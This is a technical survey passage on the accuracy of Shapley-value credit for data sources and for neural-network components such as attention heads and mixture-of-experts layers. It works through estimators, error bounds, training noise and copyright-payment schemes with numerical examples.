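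One model per source is therefore enough to score a response y for any coalition S:

score(y) = log π₀(y) + Σ [log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y)], summed over the sources i in S,

where π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives the response and πᵢ(y) is its probability after training on source i alone. The score equals the coalition model's log-probability up to a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. It can therefore rank fixed responses, but it doesn't provide a model that can write new ones.

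Tamine and colleagues divided UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses, into nine sources. They fixed a set of candidate responses for each prompt. For each coalition, they picked the candidate with the highest score and graded it with a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings). This took nine training runs instead of 511. Computing the scores for all 512 coalitions then requires only additions, so the method could enumerate the coalitions of 20 sources after 20 training runs.

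Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so the researchers also trained four small language models on coalitions of three, six and nine sources, in three different orders each. They measured how strongly each model preferred one response over another and compared the results with the reconstruction. The average difference was at most twice the difference between two training runs that varied only in random seed. The resulting Shapley values were broadly consistent across three reward models.

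This is good evidence that the reconstruction works, but it doesn't bound the error in a Shapley value. A small error in the scores can change which response ranks first, which may change the grade a lot. If the value were the odds between two responses, the sources would form a product game. QuadraSHAP's guarantee would then apply even to thousands of sources, as long as training reached the exact optimum.

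Training on sources in sequence also defines a different game from training on their combined data. If the combined data contains only a source and an identical copy of it, the optimum is the same as for the source alone, because every comparison appears twice. In sequential training, the copy multiplies the odds by the same factor again, so a source that doubles the odds would quadruple them if it appeared under two names. This could be a problem if the Shapley values determine payments.

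### Training on fewer combinations

DU-Shapley, the method that Garrido-Lucero and colleagues introduce, reduces the number of coalitions instead of the cost of each one. Because all coalition sizes have equal Shapley weight, the amount of data already present when source i joins is spread almost evenly between nothing and everything if there are many sources of similar size. DU-Shapley replaces the coalitions with n random samples from the other sources' pooled data:

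ψᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(D⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ Dᵢ) − v(D⁽ᵏ⁾)], summed over k from 0 to n − 1,

where Dᵢ is source i's data and D⁽ᵏ⁾ contains k times as many examples as the other sources hold on average. Valuing all the sources takes at most 2n² training runs, or 800 for 20 sources. With eight sources it takes up to 128, which is only half the cost of the exact answer.

The method generally draws its samples at random, but it becomes deterministic if a coalition's value depends only on how many examples it has, since the samples then only need to have the right size. Here, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks roughly as (ln n)/n when the sources' sizes stay comparable, and is zero when all the other sources are equally large. The bound contains a constant that depends on the shape of the learning curve, so an analyst needs to know that curve to calculate the bound.

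A small example, calculated for this report, shows why unequal source sizes matter. Suppose a model trained on d thousand examples scores d/(d + 1), and source i has 1,000 examples. If two other sources have 50,000 each, DU-Shapley gives i exactly its Shapley value, 0.167. If they have 1,000 and 99,000, DU-Shapley still gives 0.167, but the true value is 0.194. The method doesn't account for the orders in which i joins after only the small source, when another thousand examples still raise the score a lot.

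In tests with 10 and 20 sources, DU-Shapley was usually more accurate than permutation sampling with the same small budget. On an income-prediction dataset with 20 sources, its mean squared error was 0.0006, compared with 0.004 for ordinary sampling. In Alipour and Amiri's tests, DU-Shapley was more accurate than merging for images but less accurate for language. Unlike merging, it needs access to all the raw data.

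### What happens when there are very many sources?

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* follows one fixed source as the number of others grows. It proves that the source's Shapley value approaches a short formula:

φᵢ ≈ (dᵢ / d̄) × cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) / n.

Here dᵢ is the source's number of examples and d̄ is the average for the other sources. The factor cᵢ measures how far the source's data differ from the population average in a direction that improves the score. The sum of fractions appears because adding a source to k others shifts the mix of data by an amount proportional to 1/k, and the Shapley value averages over all k.

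The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each example corresponds to a vector of limited length.
- The value is a smooth function of the average of these vectors.
- The other sources are independent draws from one population, with a limit on their size.

The expected error of the formula is then of order 1/n. The value is of order (ln n)/n unless cᵢ is zero, so the relative error falls only as 1/ln n. Going from 100 sources to 10,000 roughly halves it. The theorem gives no numerical constant, so it can't be used to calculate an error bound for a given number of sources.

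The Shapley values shrink towards zero as the number of sources, n, grows, so an estimator's error has to shrink faster than (ln n)/n for the estimates to be useful. For permutation sampling, the proof requires the number of sampled orders to grow faster than n²/(ln n)². Ignoring constants, that is about 470 orders for 100 sources and 21,000 for 1,000. DU-Shapley meets the condition with n terms per source, as does stratified sampling. In a simulation with up to 3,500 sources, all three methods came closer to the formula as the number of sources grew.

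The second assumption excludes an important reason for buying data, which is to have more examples. If the value depends only on the average vector, ten examples are as good as ten million with the same average. The error bound for DU-Shapley instead assumes that only the number of examples matters, either overall or in each region of the input space. A real model's accuracy depends on both the number and the mix of its training examples.

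The formula is also a poor basis for payments. Its values average zero across the population, because the sources' differences from the average cancel. But the sources' Shapley values must add up to the total gain, v(N) − v(∅), so the average source is worth that gain divided by n. This amount is of order 1/n, the same order as the error that the theorem leaves out. The formula can therefore show which of many sources are better than average, but not how much an average source should receive.

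### Paying copyright holders

Reproducibility matters most when the numbers determine payments. In the three-source example, an estimate of C's credit from 100 random orders is typically off by 0.45 of the 30 points. If the sources were sharing $10 million, that error would be worth $150,000, and a second run would produce a different split. Fixing the random seed would make the result repeatable, but whoever picks the seed could try several and keep the most favourable one. With so few sources, exact enumeration avoids the problem.

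Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed paying copyright holders this way. When a user pays for a generated picture or text, the value of a coalition is the log-probability that a model trained on its data would produce the same output. The developer may first keep part of the revenue, and the rest is split among the owners in proportion to their Shapley values, with negative values set to zero.

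The owners in the experiments were four painters, four brands or five collections of text, so there were at most 32 coalitions. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts received the highest value, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings received a negative one. Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a few owners, because a very small source's share would be tiny and noisy.

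Dividing by the total makes the payments more sensitive to error. Suppose four owners each have a true value of 1, and every estimate is within 0.01. An owner entitled to 25% of the revenue then receives at most 25.4%. If each true value is only 0.01, one owner could receive everything under the same guarantee. True values can be very small when the output has little to do with any owner's data. For logos of brands outside the training data, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of fairness, but the owners would still divide the full payment for data that had hardly helped. A guarantee for payments therefore needs a tolerance that is small compared with the total value, not just with the price.

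Even if the Shapley values for each request are exact, calculating them for only a sample of requests introduces error. A commercial service may handle millions of requests a day, so Wang and colleagues suggest calculating the shares for a random sample and applying the average to the whole day's income. If an owner's share varies between requests with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a sample of 10,000 requests gives a standard error of 0.2 points, or $20,000 on $10 million of income.

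Exact values also do not prevent manipulation. If two owners hold the same useful text, each gets half its value. If one of them registers it under two names, each of the three names gets a third, so that owner collects two thirds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that copying, merging or splitting data could distort the shares, but they do not solve the problem.

Later work has looked more closely at the contracts. *AME* (2026) extends the question to markets in which contributors supply models and prompts as well as data. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study music generators and ask how much of a creator's pay should depend on an uncertain attribution score. They calculate the royalty rate by dividing the score's quality, meaning how well it predicts the true contribution (normally from 0 to 1), by the creator's risk aversion. A creator with a score quality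 of 0.2 and a risk aversion of 2 would get a 10% royalty rate and a fixed fee for the rest. This rule assumes that someone wants payments to follow contributions, because a platform that only maximises its profit would pay a fixed fee.

Zhang and colleagues tested attribution methods on an audio model with 22 music catalogues. They treated the effect of leaving out each catalogue as its true contribution. The scores were so noisy that a fixed fee was best for nearly all creators. For six of the catalogues, one method's scores moved in the opposite direction from the true contributions. Two methods can also rank creators similarly while their scores differ by orders of magnitude, so the rank correlations that researchers often report for data valuation are weak evidence that a method would produce the right payments.

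## What can be guaranteed for neurons, attention heads and experts?

Crediting a network's components requires no retraining, but even a small network has more components than most companies have data suppliers. Trying every coalition is therefore seldom possible, and researchers have mostly sampled coalitions instead. They took enough samples to find a few dominant components, but far too few to guarantee the accuracy of most individual values.

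### Finding the most important neurons

In their 2020 study of image classifiers, Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the 100 most important filters, not to value every filter precisely, so they could use two shortcuts. Their program removes filters in random order and stops once accuracy falls below a threshold, recording zero for the filters that remain. It also keeps a confidence interval for each filter and stops sampling that filter once the interval lies clearly above or below the 100th-largest estimate. On SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter, while this method took fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

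The resulting ranking identified filters that Inception-v3 relies on. Switching off the top ten cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and switching off the top 20 cut it to 8%. Switching off 20 random filters made no difference.

The confidence intervals come from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which combines the sample variance with a term for the largest possible contribution. This term protects against samples that happen to contain no decisive coalition. The intervals are therefore valid for finite samples, but only with a stated probability, and they don't cover the bias from stopping early. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling but bases its intervals on a normal approximation, which loses the finite-sample guarantee.

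### The experts of Mixtral

Dixit and colleagues valued the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B with 1,000 random orders. They compressed the model to four bits per parameter to speed it up, but the run still took just under nine days on one A100 GPU, or about 256,000 evaluations at three seconds each.

The estimates have no stated error bound, but Hoeffding's inequality gives one. With 1,000 orders and accuracies between 0 and 1, there is a 95% probability that every estimate is within 0.136 of its true value. The model's average accuracy on the test tasks was 87.8%, so the average expert's value is at most 0.0034, a fortieth of that margin. If each expert's contributions had a standard deviation of 0.05, the empirical Bernstein inequality would reduce the margin to about 0.065, still far too wide. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 with Hoeffding's inequality would take the same GPU about four and a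 half years.

The true errors are probably much smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error after 1,000 orders is 0.0016, or about half the average value. That error is too large to rank ordinary experts reliably but small enough to find an exceptional one.

Dixit and colleagues found one expert in the first layer whose removal alone lowered average accuracy by 16%. Removing the other seven experts in that layer hardly mattered. The paper doesn't specify whether the 16% is relative or in percentage points, so accuracy fell to either 74% or 72%.

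They then removed experts according to their value for arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, school math problems on which it normally scores about 65%. Removing the 70 least valuable experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single highly valued expert lowered it by about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved it. The ranking therefore carried over to a new task, at least at its extremes, but these tests can't reveal errors among the experts in the middle.

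Sampling is unnecessary for some purposes. Each layer has only eight experts, which form 256 coalitions. An analyst who varies one layer at a time and leaves the others intact could evaluate every coalition in all 32 layers with about 8,200 runs, or seven hours at the same speed. This would give exact Shapley values for 32 small games, but those values would miss redundancy between layers. If an expert in layer 5 can compensate for the loss of one in layer 4, neither gets credit for the function they share, because the other is always present.

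### Can pairs stand in for all coalitions?

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scored the attention heads of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, without switching any heads off. Bouchaffra ran 500 GSM8K problems through the model and recorded which words each head attended to most. A coalition's value is the entropy of its heads' recorded patterns, which measures how much the patterns vary between problems, not how much a head contributes to correct answers.

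The study also considers only single heads and pairs. In any game, each group of players has a *Harsanyi dividend*, which measures what the group adds beyond what its smaller subgroups already add. A player's Shapley value is the sum of the dividends of every group it belongs to, each divided by the size of the group. The scores for TinyLlama's heads include each head's own dividend and half the dividend of each pair it belongs to, but leave out all larger groups.

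The study does not bound the omitted terms, and its measurements suggest they are large. In the first layer of GPT-2, the pair dividends lie between 5.4 and 6.2, and the one triple reported as an example has a dividend of −5.4. Each of the 12 heads belongs to 55 triples. If every triple had a dividend of −5.4, the triples would lower a head's value by 99, while the single and pair terms add up to only about 39.

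The shortcut fails badly on BERT's first layer. Almost all of the layer's pair dividends are 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest entropy 500 examples can produce. A pair reaches this maximum only if each head has a different pattern for every example. Every non-empty coalition then has the same value, 6.215, so by symmetry each of the 12 heads has a Shapley value of 6.215/12, or 0.52, whereas the pairwise formula gives 40.4.

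A sign error explains part of this discrepancy. With entropy as the value, two heads that duplicate each other should have a negative pair dividend, but the study's formula adds it as a positive number. Correcting the sign gives −28, which is still far from 0.52. Bouchaffra rejects the exact calculation because 12 heads have 4,096 subsets. But the attention patterns had already been recorded, so each subset required only a count over 500 rows, with no further runs of the model.

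The scores were still somewhat useful for choosing which heads to remove. When Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. For removals of 12% or less, choosing heads at random sometimes worked better.

*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) also avoids extra runs by counting how often a model's router selects each combination of experts. It estimates the value of a smaller combination from these counts, using a scaling factor that depends on which expert is missing. The same combination can therefore have several values, so the method does not define a single game whose Shapley values the scores could approximate. Zhang states that the method does not aim to recover exact Shapley values.

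*Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound and applies its method to models with up to 122 billion parameters. For each layer, the method builds a matrix F from a single pass over sample texts. Each diagonal entry measures how strongly one expert contributes to the layer's output, and each of the other entries measures how strongly two experts contribute together. The estimated damage from removing a set of experts is the sum of all entries of F that involve only those experts. In GLM-4.5-Air, the pair entries were on average a third as large as the diagonal ones, so scoring each expert separately ignores substantial joint effects.

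This estimate is a game with only single and pair terms. Tseng and colleagues use it to choose which experts to remove. Its exact Shapley values are also easy to compute, because each expert's value is the sum of its row in F.

The theorem bounds the error from replacing removed experts with the router's next choices. The squared error is at most (1 + ρ)² times the square of the removed experts' combined strength, where ρ is the ratio between the largest and smallest expert outputs. With ρ = 3, the factor is 16. The bound covers one layer's output for one token, not the model's accuracy, and it leaves out the error from rescaling the remaining experts. In practice, the method averages each pair's entry only over tokens that use both experts, so it doesn't minimise exactly the quantity in the theorem.

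### Fitting a simpler game to the attention heads

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, switch heads off and fit a surrogate to the results. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on history questions, treating the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers as the players and setting absent heads' outputs to zero. With 5,000 evaluations per group of layers, they fitted boosted decision trees to the accuracies and converted the trees into a sum of Fourier terms. A Fourier term for a set T of heads takes one value when an even number of them are present and the opposite value when the number is odd. The surrogate's Shapley values then follow exactly:

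φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members,

where F(T) is the coefficient of the term for T.

Butler and colleagues used the surrogate to choose which heads to remove, and the resulting models were more accurate than those pruned using a linear fit. They also found that interactions between heads in the same layer were much more important in deeper layers, so a purely additive surrogate would probably be least accurate there.

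The surrogate's Shapley values can be computed exactly, but the surrogate only approximates the model's accuracy. Since 96 heads share at most one unit of accuracy, their average value is about 0.01 or less. To guarantee an error no larger than that, the bound from *Shapley Context Pruning* would require the surrogate to be within 0.005 of the true accuracy on all 2⁹⁶ coalitions. ProxySPEX instead measures average fit, with equal weight on every coalition. More than 99% of coalitions contain between 34 and 62 heads, but these sizes carry only about 30% of the weight in a Shapley value. A surrogate could therefore fit almost perfectly on average and still be wrong on the coalitions that carry the other 70%.

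Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) use far fewer evaluations in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They assume that only a few heads matter for a given task and that their effects roughly add up, and they treat all interactions between heads as noise. With 300 evaluations, they covered all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Across their models and tasks, switching off five of the selected heads reduced performance on the relevant task by up to 60%, with little effect on other tasks.

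If the heads' effects were additive, these scores would estimate the Shapley values directly. In general, if each head stays on independently with a fixed probability t, its coefficient in an ordinary linear regression estimates only its average marginal contribution at that t. (Bair and colleagues' version also shrinks the coefficients towards zero.) The Shapley value averages this contribution over every t from 0 to 1, so the method amounts to quadrature with a single node.

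### Learning an order or proving a circuit

Some researchers have dropped Shapley values altogether. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one score per component while the model's weights stay fixed. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random number k of components to keep.
2. Turn the scores into dials between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher dials for higher scores.
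3. Run the model on one input, mixing each component's output with its output on a contrasting input according to its dial.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

Because k changes at every step, a single training run ranks components in the order to keep them for circuits of any size. The method scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the parts of a model responsible for its behaviour. The runner-up scored 1.95.

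The benchmark keeps the original outputs of only the highest-ranked components, measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, and averages this share over circuits of different sizes. The share can exceed 1, and Arora and colleagues point out that large circuits dominate the average. They added a measure that rewards small circuits. On that measure, the method was either best or slightly behind *integrated gradients*, an older method, depending on the kind of component.

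The learned order is a strong alternative for choosing which components to keep. But it can't divide credit among them, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. The scores also don't add up to the model's performance, and there is no true value to measure an error ε against.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan give deterministic guarantees for components in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They use network verification to prove that a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components, gives nearly the same output as the full network for every input in a continuous region. They tested this on image classifiers small enough for current verifiers to handle. Circuits found by other, sampling-based methods stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

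Proving that a circuit preserves a model's output does little to bound Shapley values, even for components outside it. Suppose a proof showed that the output barely changes as long as a circuit of nine components is present. An outside component would then contribute almost nothing to coalitions that contain the whole circuit. But in a random ordering, all nine come before it only one time in ten, so the proof would not bound its contribution to the coalitions that carry the other 90% of its Shapley weight. Applying Verified SHAP's branching to on/off switches for components would cover those coalitions too, but its bounds are already too loose for large transformers.

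### Can quadrature work across layers?

QuadraSHAP is fast because the average over random coalitions splits into a product with one factor per player. A network's layers can have the same property, as a case worked out here shows. Suppose each layer adds a linear function of its input to that input, and a gate m turns the addition on (m = 1) or off (m = 0). The layer then multiplies its input by I + mA, where A is the layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. A network of L layers multiplies its input by the product of L such matrices.

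Each gate appears in only one matrix, so if every gate is independently on with probability t, the average output is the product of the average matrices, I + tA. One forward pass with every gate set to t gives the average over all 2ᴸ coalitions, and one backward pass gives the slope for every gate. Along the path from t = 0 to t = 1, these slopes are polynomials of degree at most L − 1, so ⌈L/2⌉ quadrature nodes give exact Shapley values. A network with 32 layers needs 16 forward and 16 backward passes instead of 4.3 billion evaluations.

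Splitting each layer into heads requires no extra nodes, because the heads' outputs add up within the layer and so the degree stays the same. If the heads were linear, 16 nodes would also be enough for all 1,024 heads of a 32-layer model.

The simplest example has two layers that each multiply a single number:

f = (1 + m₁)(1 + 2m₂).

The output is 1 with both layers off, 2 with only the first on, 3 with only the second on, and 6 with both on. Layer 1 adds 1 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 2. Layer 2 adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. Evaluating the slopes, 1 + 2t and 2 + 2t, at the single node t = 0.5 gives the same values.

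Now suppose the network subtracts 3 from this output and applies a ReLU, giving max(0, f − 3). The result is 3 if both layers are on and 0 otherwise. The layers are now interchangeable, so each gets 1.5. But setting the gates to fractions no longer gives the average over coalitions. At t = 0.5, f is 1.5 × 2 = 3, so the ReLU's output is 0. The average over the four coalitions is 0.75, since one of them gives 3 and the others give 0.

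If we ignore this and integrate the slopes anyway, we get zero up to t = 0.5, because the ReLU's slope is zero there. From t = 0.5 to t = 1, the slope 1 + 2t contributes 1.25 and the slope 2 + 2t contributes 1.75.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of f | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley values of max(0, f − 3) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gates scaled continuously, max(0, f − 3) | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 |

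The last row gives the *Aumann-Shapley* values, which instead measure how much each layer contributes as all the layers are turned up together from zero to full strength. Integrated gradients applies this calculation to a network's inputs or internal activations. Arora and colleagues describe the method as averaging the gradient along a straight line between two inputs and multiplying it by the change in each component. Using more points along the line makes the estimate more accurate, but here it would converge to 1.25 instead of 1.5. Checking the total wouldn't reveal the difference, because both rows add up to 3.

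### Which parts of a transformer get in the way?

Activation functions cause the problem in the last example, and every feed-forward block in a transformer has them. Attention causes another problem, even before the softmax, because it multiplies queries, keys and values, and an earlier component can feed more than one of these. Suppose component 1 feeds both the query and the key, and component 2 feeds the value, so that the output is m₁ × m₁ × m₂. The output is 1 only if both components are on, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Scaling the gates continuously gives component 1 a credit of 2/3, because its gate appears twice in the product.

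The softmax then divides by a sum over all positions, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Normalisation layers have the same effect because they divide by the overall size of the signal, so each component changes the scale of all the others. In a mixture of experts, removing one expert also makes the router select another and recalculate the weights of the rest.

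None of this increases the number of quadrature nodes. The formula in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the average slope is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 for any game with n players, so ⌈n/2⌉ nodes are always enough. The difficulty is still computing the average over coalitions at each node. *Owen sampling*, the method in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020), uses a fixed grid of values for t and estimates the average at each one from random coalitions. Because the coalitions are random, the result still has a failure probability.

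Another option is to freeze the non-linear parts. An analyst can record the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and the slope of each activation function in the full network, then hold them fixed. This makes the network linear in each gate, and quadrature gives exact credit for this frozen version. However, the frozen network only approximates the real one, and probably does so poorly when most components are off, because the recorded values come from a run with all of them on.

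### The last step before the output

We can still compute exact Shapley values at the end of the network. Each head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, and the model computes its score for each possible next word from that total. If we hold the components' outputs fixed and ignore the last normalisation layer, each score is a sum with one term per component, and that term is the component's Shapley value. One forward pass gives all the terms.

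The normalisation layer matters a lot, though. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared each GPT-2 Small attention head's term in this sum, with the normalisation scale frozen, to the actual change in the score after subtracting the head's output from the total and recalculating the scale. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the actual change.

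Baroni and colleagues then removed all the normalisation layers from GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, retraining briefly after each removal. The difference disappeared because the last step had become exactly additive. The models' prediction loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 on a filtered test set. But the credit scores describe the retrained model, and they warn that its internals are similar to the original's but not identical.

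With larger components, we can also get exact values without changing the model. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention blocks and 12 feed-forward blocks. Together with the input embedding, they make 25 players, which form about 34 million coalitions. Evaluating a coalition only requires adding its players' stored output vectors and normalising once, so an ordinary computer could enumerate all the coalitions within minutes. Enumeration is impossible for the 144 separate heads, but each sampled evaluation would take just as little computation.

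These values measure only a component's direct effect on the output. If a head in an early layer mainly supplies information to a later head, the later head gets the credit, and the early one may get almost none even if the model fails without it.

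## Which errors does a guarantee leave out?

An ε-exact method bounds only the error from adding up marginal contributions in a game that the analyst has already defined. Other errors arise when the analyst chooses that game, measures its values and stores the results. For example, an exact value for a component's direct effect can be the wrong number for someone who wants to know which components the model can't do without.

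| Source of error | Example | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of value function | Scoring by accuracy when another score is just as reasonable | Compare the credit under each reasonable choice |
| Surrogate | Merging models instead of retraining | Evaluate some coalitions in the intended game |
| Randomness in training or generation | A second run on the same data scores differently | Repeat the runs and average |
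| Finite test or background data | 1,000 test questions stand in for all future ones | Measure how much the values vary between questions |
| Summation | Sampled coalitions, or too few quadrature nodes | Use an ε-exact method or a sampling bound |
| Rounding | Numbers stored to seven digits | Calculate with more digits |

The reported value differs from the intended one by at most the sum of these six errors. If training noise contributes 0.01, reducing the summation error from 0.001 to 0.000001 hardly matters.

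### Different scores, different credit

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued the same training examples twice, once by the model's accuracy and once by its F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of examples and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

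On a breast cancer dataset the correlation was 0.95, so the choice of score hardly mattered. On a credit dataset it was −0.47, so nearly three quarters of the pairs reversed order. Sampling error can't explain the negative correlation, because it would push the correlation towards zero, and five repeated estimates all gave nearly the same result.

Checking for this problem takes little extra computation, because an analyst can score the same trained models in several ways. If the value function is a weighted mix of two scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, linearity also gives the Shapley values for every possible mix:

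φ(mix) = ν × φ(first score) + (1 − ν) × φ(second score),

where ν is the weight on the first score. The analyst can then see how far the ranking changes as ν goes from 0 to 1.

### What replaces an absent component?

For components, the value function also depends on what replaces an absent one. Suppose an attention head produces the same output for every input. If the analyst replaces absent heads with their average output, removing this head changes nothing and its Shapley value is zero. If the analyst sets absent heads to zero, the same head may get a lot of credit, because later layers were trained with its constant output present.

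*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that replacing a component's output with zero is an arbitrary choice, not a neutral one. Averages can also be a poor choice. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found in preliminary tests that replacing heads with their averages often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so it used zeros instead. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that harms the model least, which by definition gives a component the lowest importance that any constant could.

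Even a small difference in the code can produce nearly unrelated results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of setting a head to zero in a model that had to copy text. An attention block computes each head's output, then mixes the outputs. The code for the two versions looks much the same, but zeroing a head's channels before the mixing removes that head, while zeroing the same channels after the mixing removes a bit of every head. The heads' measured effects had a correlation of 0.057 between the two versions, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

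That experiment removed one head at a time. A Shapley calculation would repeat the error in every coalition, and even an exact sum would include it.

The choice of replacement sometimes matters less. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested its recall of facts. The feed-forward block in the first layer ranked highest whether the replacement was zero, an average or the output for another input, although the sizes of the effects changed.

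### How good are the shortcuts?

Neither the Taylor expansion in In-Run Data Shapley nor model merging has a useful numerical bound for a real model, so analysts have to measure the surrogate error on examples. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-70B. It used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each head's output, then made the replacements and measured the actual effects.

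The estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.983, and their top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60. The shortcut found the few heads with large effects but was much less reliable at ordering the rest. An ordinary correlation coefficient can be high despite this because a few large effects dominate it.

A shortcut that works under one rule for replacing absent components may fail under another. Arora and colleagues found that some gradient-based methods did well when absent components took their outputs from a contrasting input, but much worse when those outputs were set to zero.

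### Training noise in "exact" values

Suppose ten data sources are the players, and an analyst trains one model on each of the 1,024 coalitions, so the summation error is zero. Each score still depends on the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Suppose the seed adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every score, and the analyst wants the average over many seeds.

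The effect on the Shapley values, worked out here, follows from the weights in the Shapley sum. Each coalition's score enters player i's value once. Its weight has size 1/(n × C(n − 1, k)), where k is the number of members other than i. Adding up the squared weights gives

variance of φᵢ = (2σ²/n²) × Σ 1/C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to n − 1.

For ten sources the sum is 2.317, so each "exact" value has a standard deviation of 0.215σ. The difference between two sources' values has a standard deviation of 0.242σ. If σ is one percentage point and the true values of two sources differ by 0.2 points, the less valuable source gets the higher computed value about 20% of the time.

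Averaging four runs for every coalition would halve the noise but take 3,072 extra training runs. Repeating only the coalitions with large weights takes far fewer. The empty coalition, the full one, the ten single sources and the ten coalitions that leave out one source together account for 91% of the variance. Averaging ten runs for each of these 22 coalitions takes 198 extra runs and reduces the noise to 0.091σ.

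As the number of sources n grows, the noise in each value falls to roughly 2σ/n. The average value also falls in proportion to 1/n, so the noise stays about the same size relative to the values.

### Changing the weights to resist noise

Wang and Jia (*Data Banzhaf*, 2022) measured how much training noise reorders a ranking. They took 2,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and mislabeled a tenth of them. Each valuation method could sample up to 50,000 coalitions. They trained a neural network on every sampled coalition with five different seeds, then compared how the five resulting sets of values ranked 20 images.

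The average rank correlation between seeds was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, so each method's ranking from one seed was almost no help in predicting its ranking from another. The correlation was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, which give every coalition equal weight.

Part of this difference comes from the estimators. A budget of 50,000 evaluations covers only 25 random orders of 2,000 images, which leaves noise of 0.28σ in each Shapley estimate. The Banzhaf estimator compares the average score of sampled coalitions that contain an image with the average score of those that don't. Each average covers about 25,000 scores, so the estimate's noise is only 0.009σ. The five runs also used the same sampled coalitions, so 0.856 measures resistance to training noise, not closeness to the true Banzhaf values.

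Equal weights reduce the effect of noise even without sampling. The Shapley value puts large weights on a few very small and very large coalitions, so noise in those few scores has a large effect. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally. With ten sources and every coalition evaluated, the noise is 0.0625σ in a Banzhaf value and 0.215σ in a Shapley value.

Wang and Jia also prove a result for the worst possible noise. Suppose one player adds at least τ more than another, on average, to coalitions of every size. A rule's *safety margin* is the length of the shortest vector of errors in all coalition scores that could reverse its ranking of two such players. With ten players, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, 5.8τ for the Shapley value and 16τ for the Banzhaf value. No rule that satisfies all the Shapley axioms except possibly efficiency has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value.

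Giving up efficiency matters when the values determine payments. In the earlier example with three data sources, the Banzhaf values of 18.75, 6.25 and 3.75 add up to 28.75 points, although the sources together raised accuracy by 30.

A more stable ranking also isn't always more useful. Wang and Jia used Banzhaf and Shapley values to look for mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. Banzhaf values did better on eight, Shapley values did better on four, and they tied on one. Tamine and colleagues found that Banzhaf rankings usually depended less on the choice between accuracy and F1. On the credit dataset, the correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings was 0.87 for Banzhaf values and −0.47 for Shapley values. But on the Pol dataset, it was 0.40 for Banzhaf values and 0.67 for Shapley values.

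### When the output or the data are random

Language models usually sample their words at random, so two evaluations of the same coalition can differ even without retraining. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which Shapley axioms still hold under this randomness. The players are parts of a prompt, and a coalition's value can be, for example, how closely the answer to a partial prompt resembles the answer to the full one.

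If the program draws a new answer every time it needs a coalition's value, efficiency fails because the positive and negative terms for each intermediate coalition come from different draws and no longer cancel. Symmetry and the null player axiom hold only conditionally. For example, two parts get equal credit if their observed values match in every coalition, but random answers make this unlikely even when the parts have identical true effects.

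Storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores all three axioms, but they then apply to one random version of the game. With ten parts and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each coalition's answer, a part with no effect still gets credit with a standard deviation of 0.215σ. Storing answers doesn't reduce this noise, because the calculation for each part uses every coalition only once anyway.

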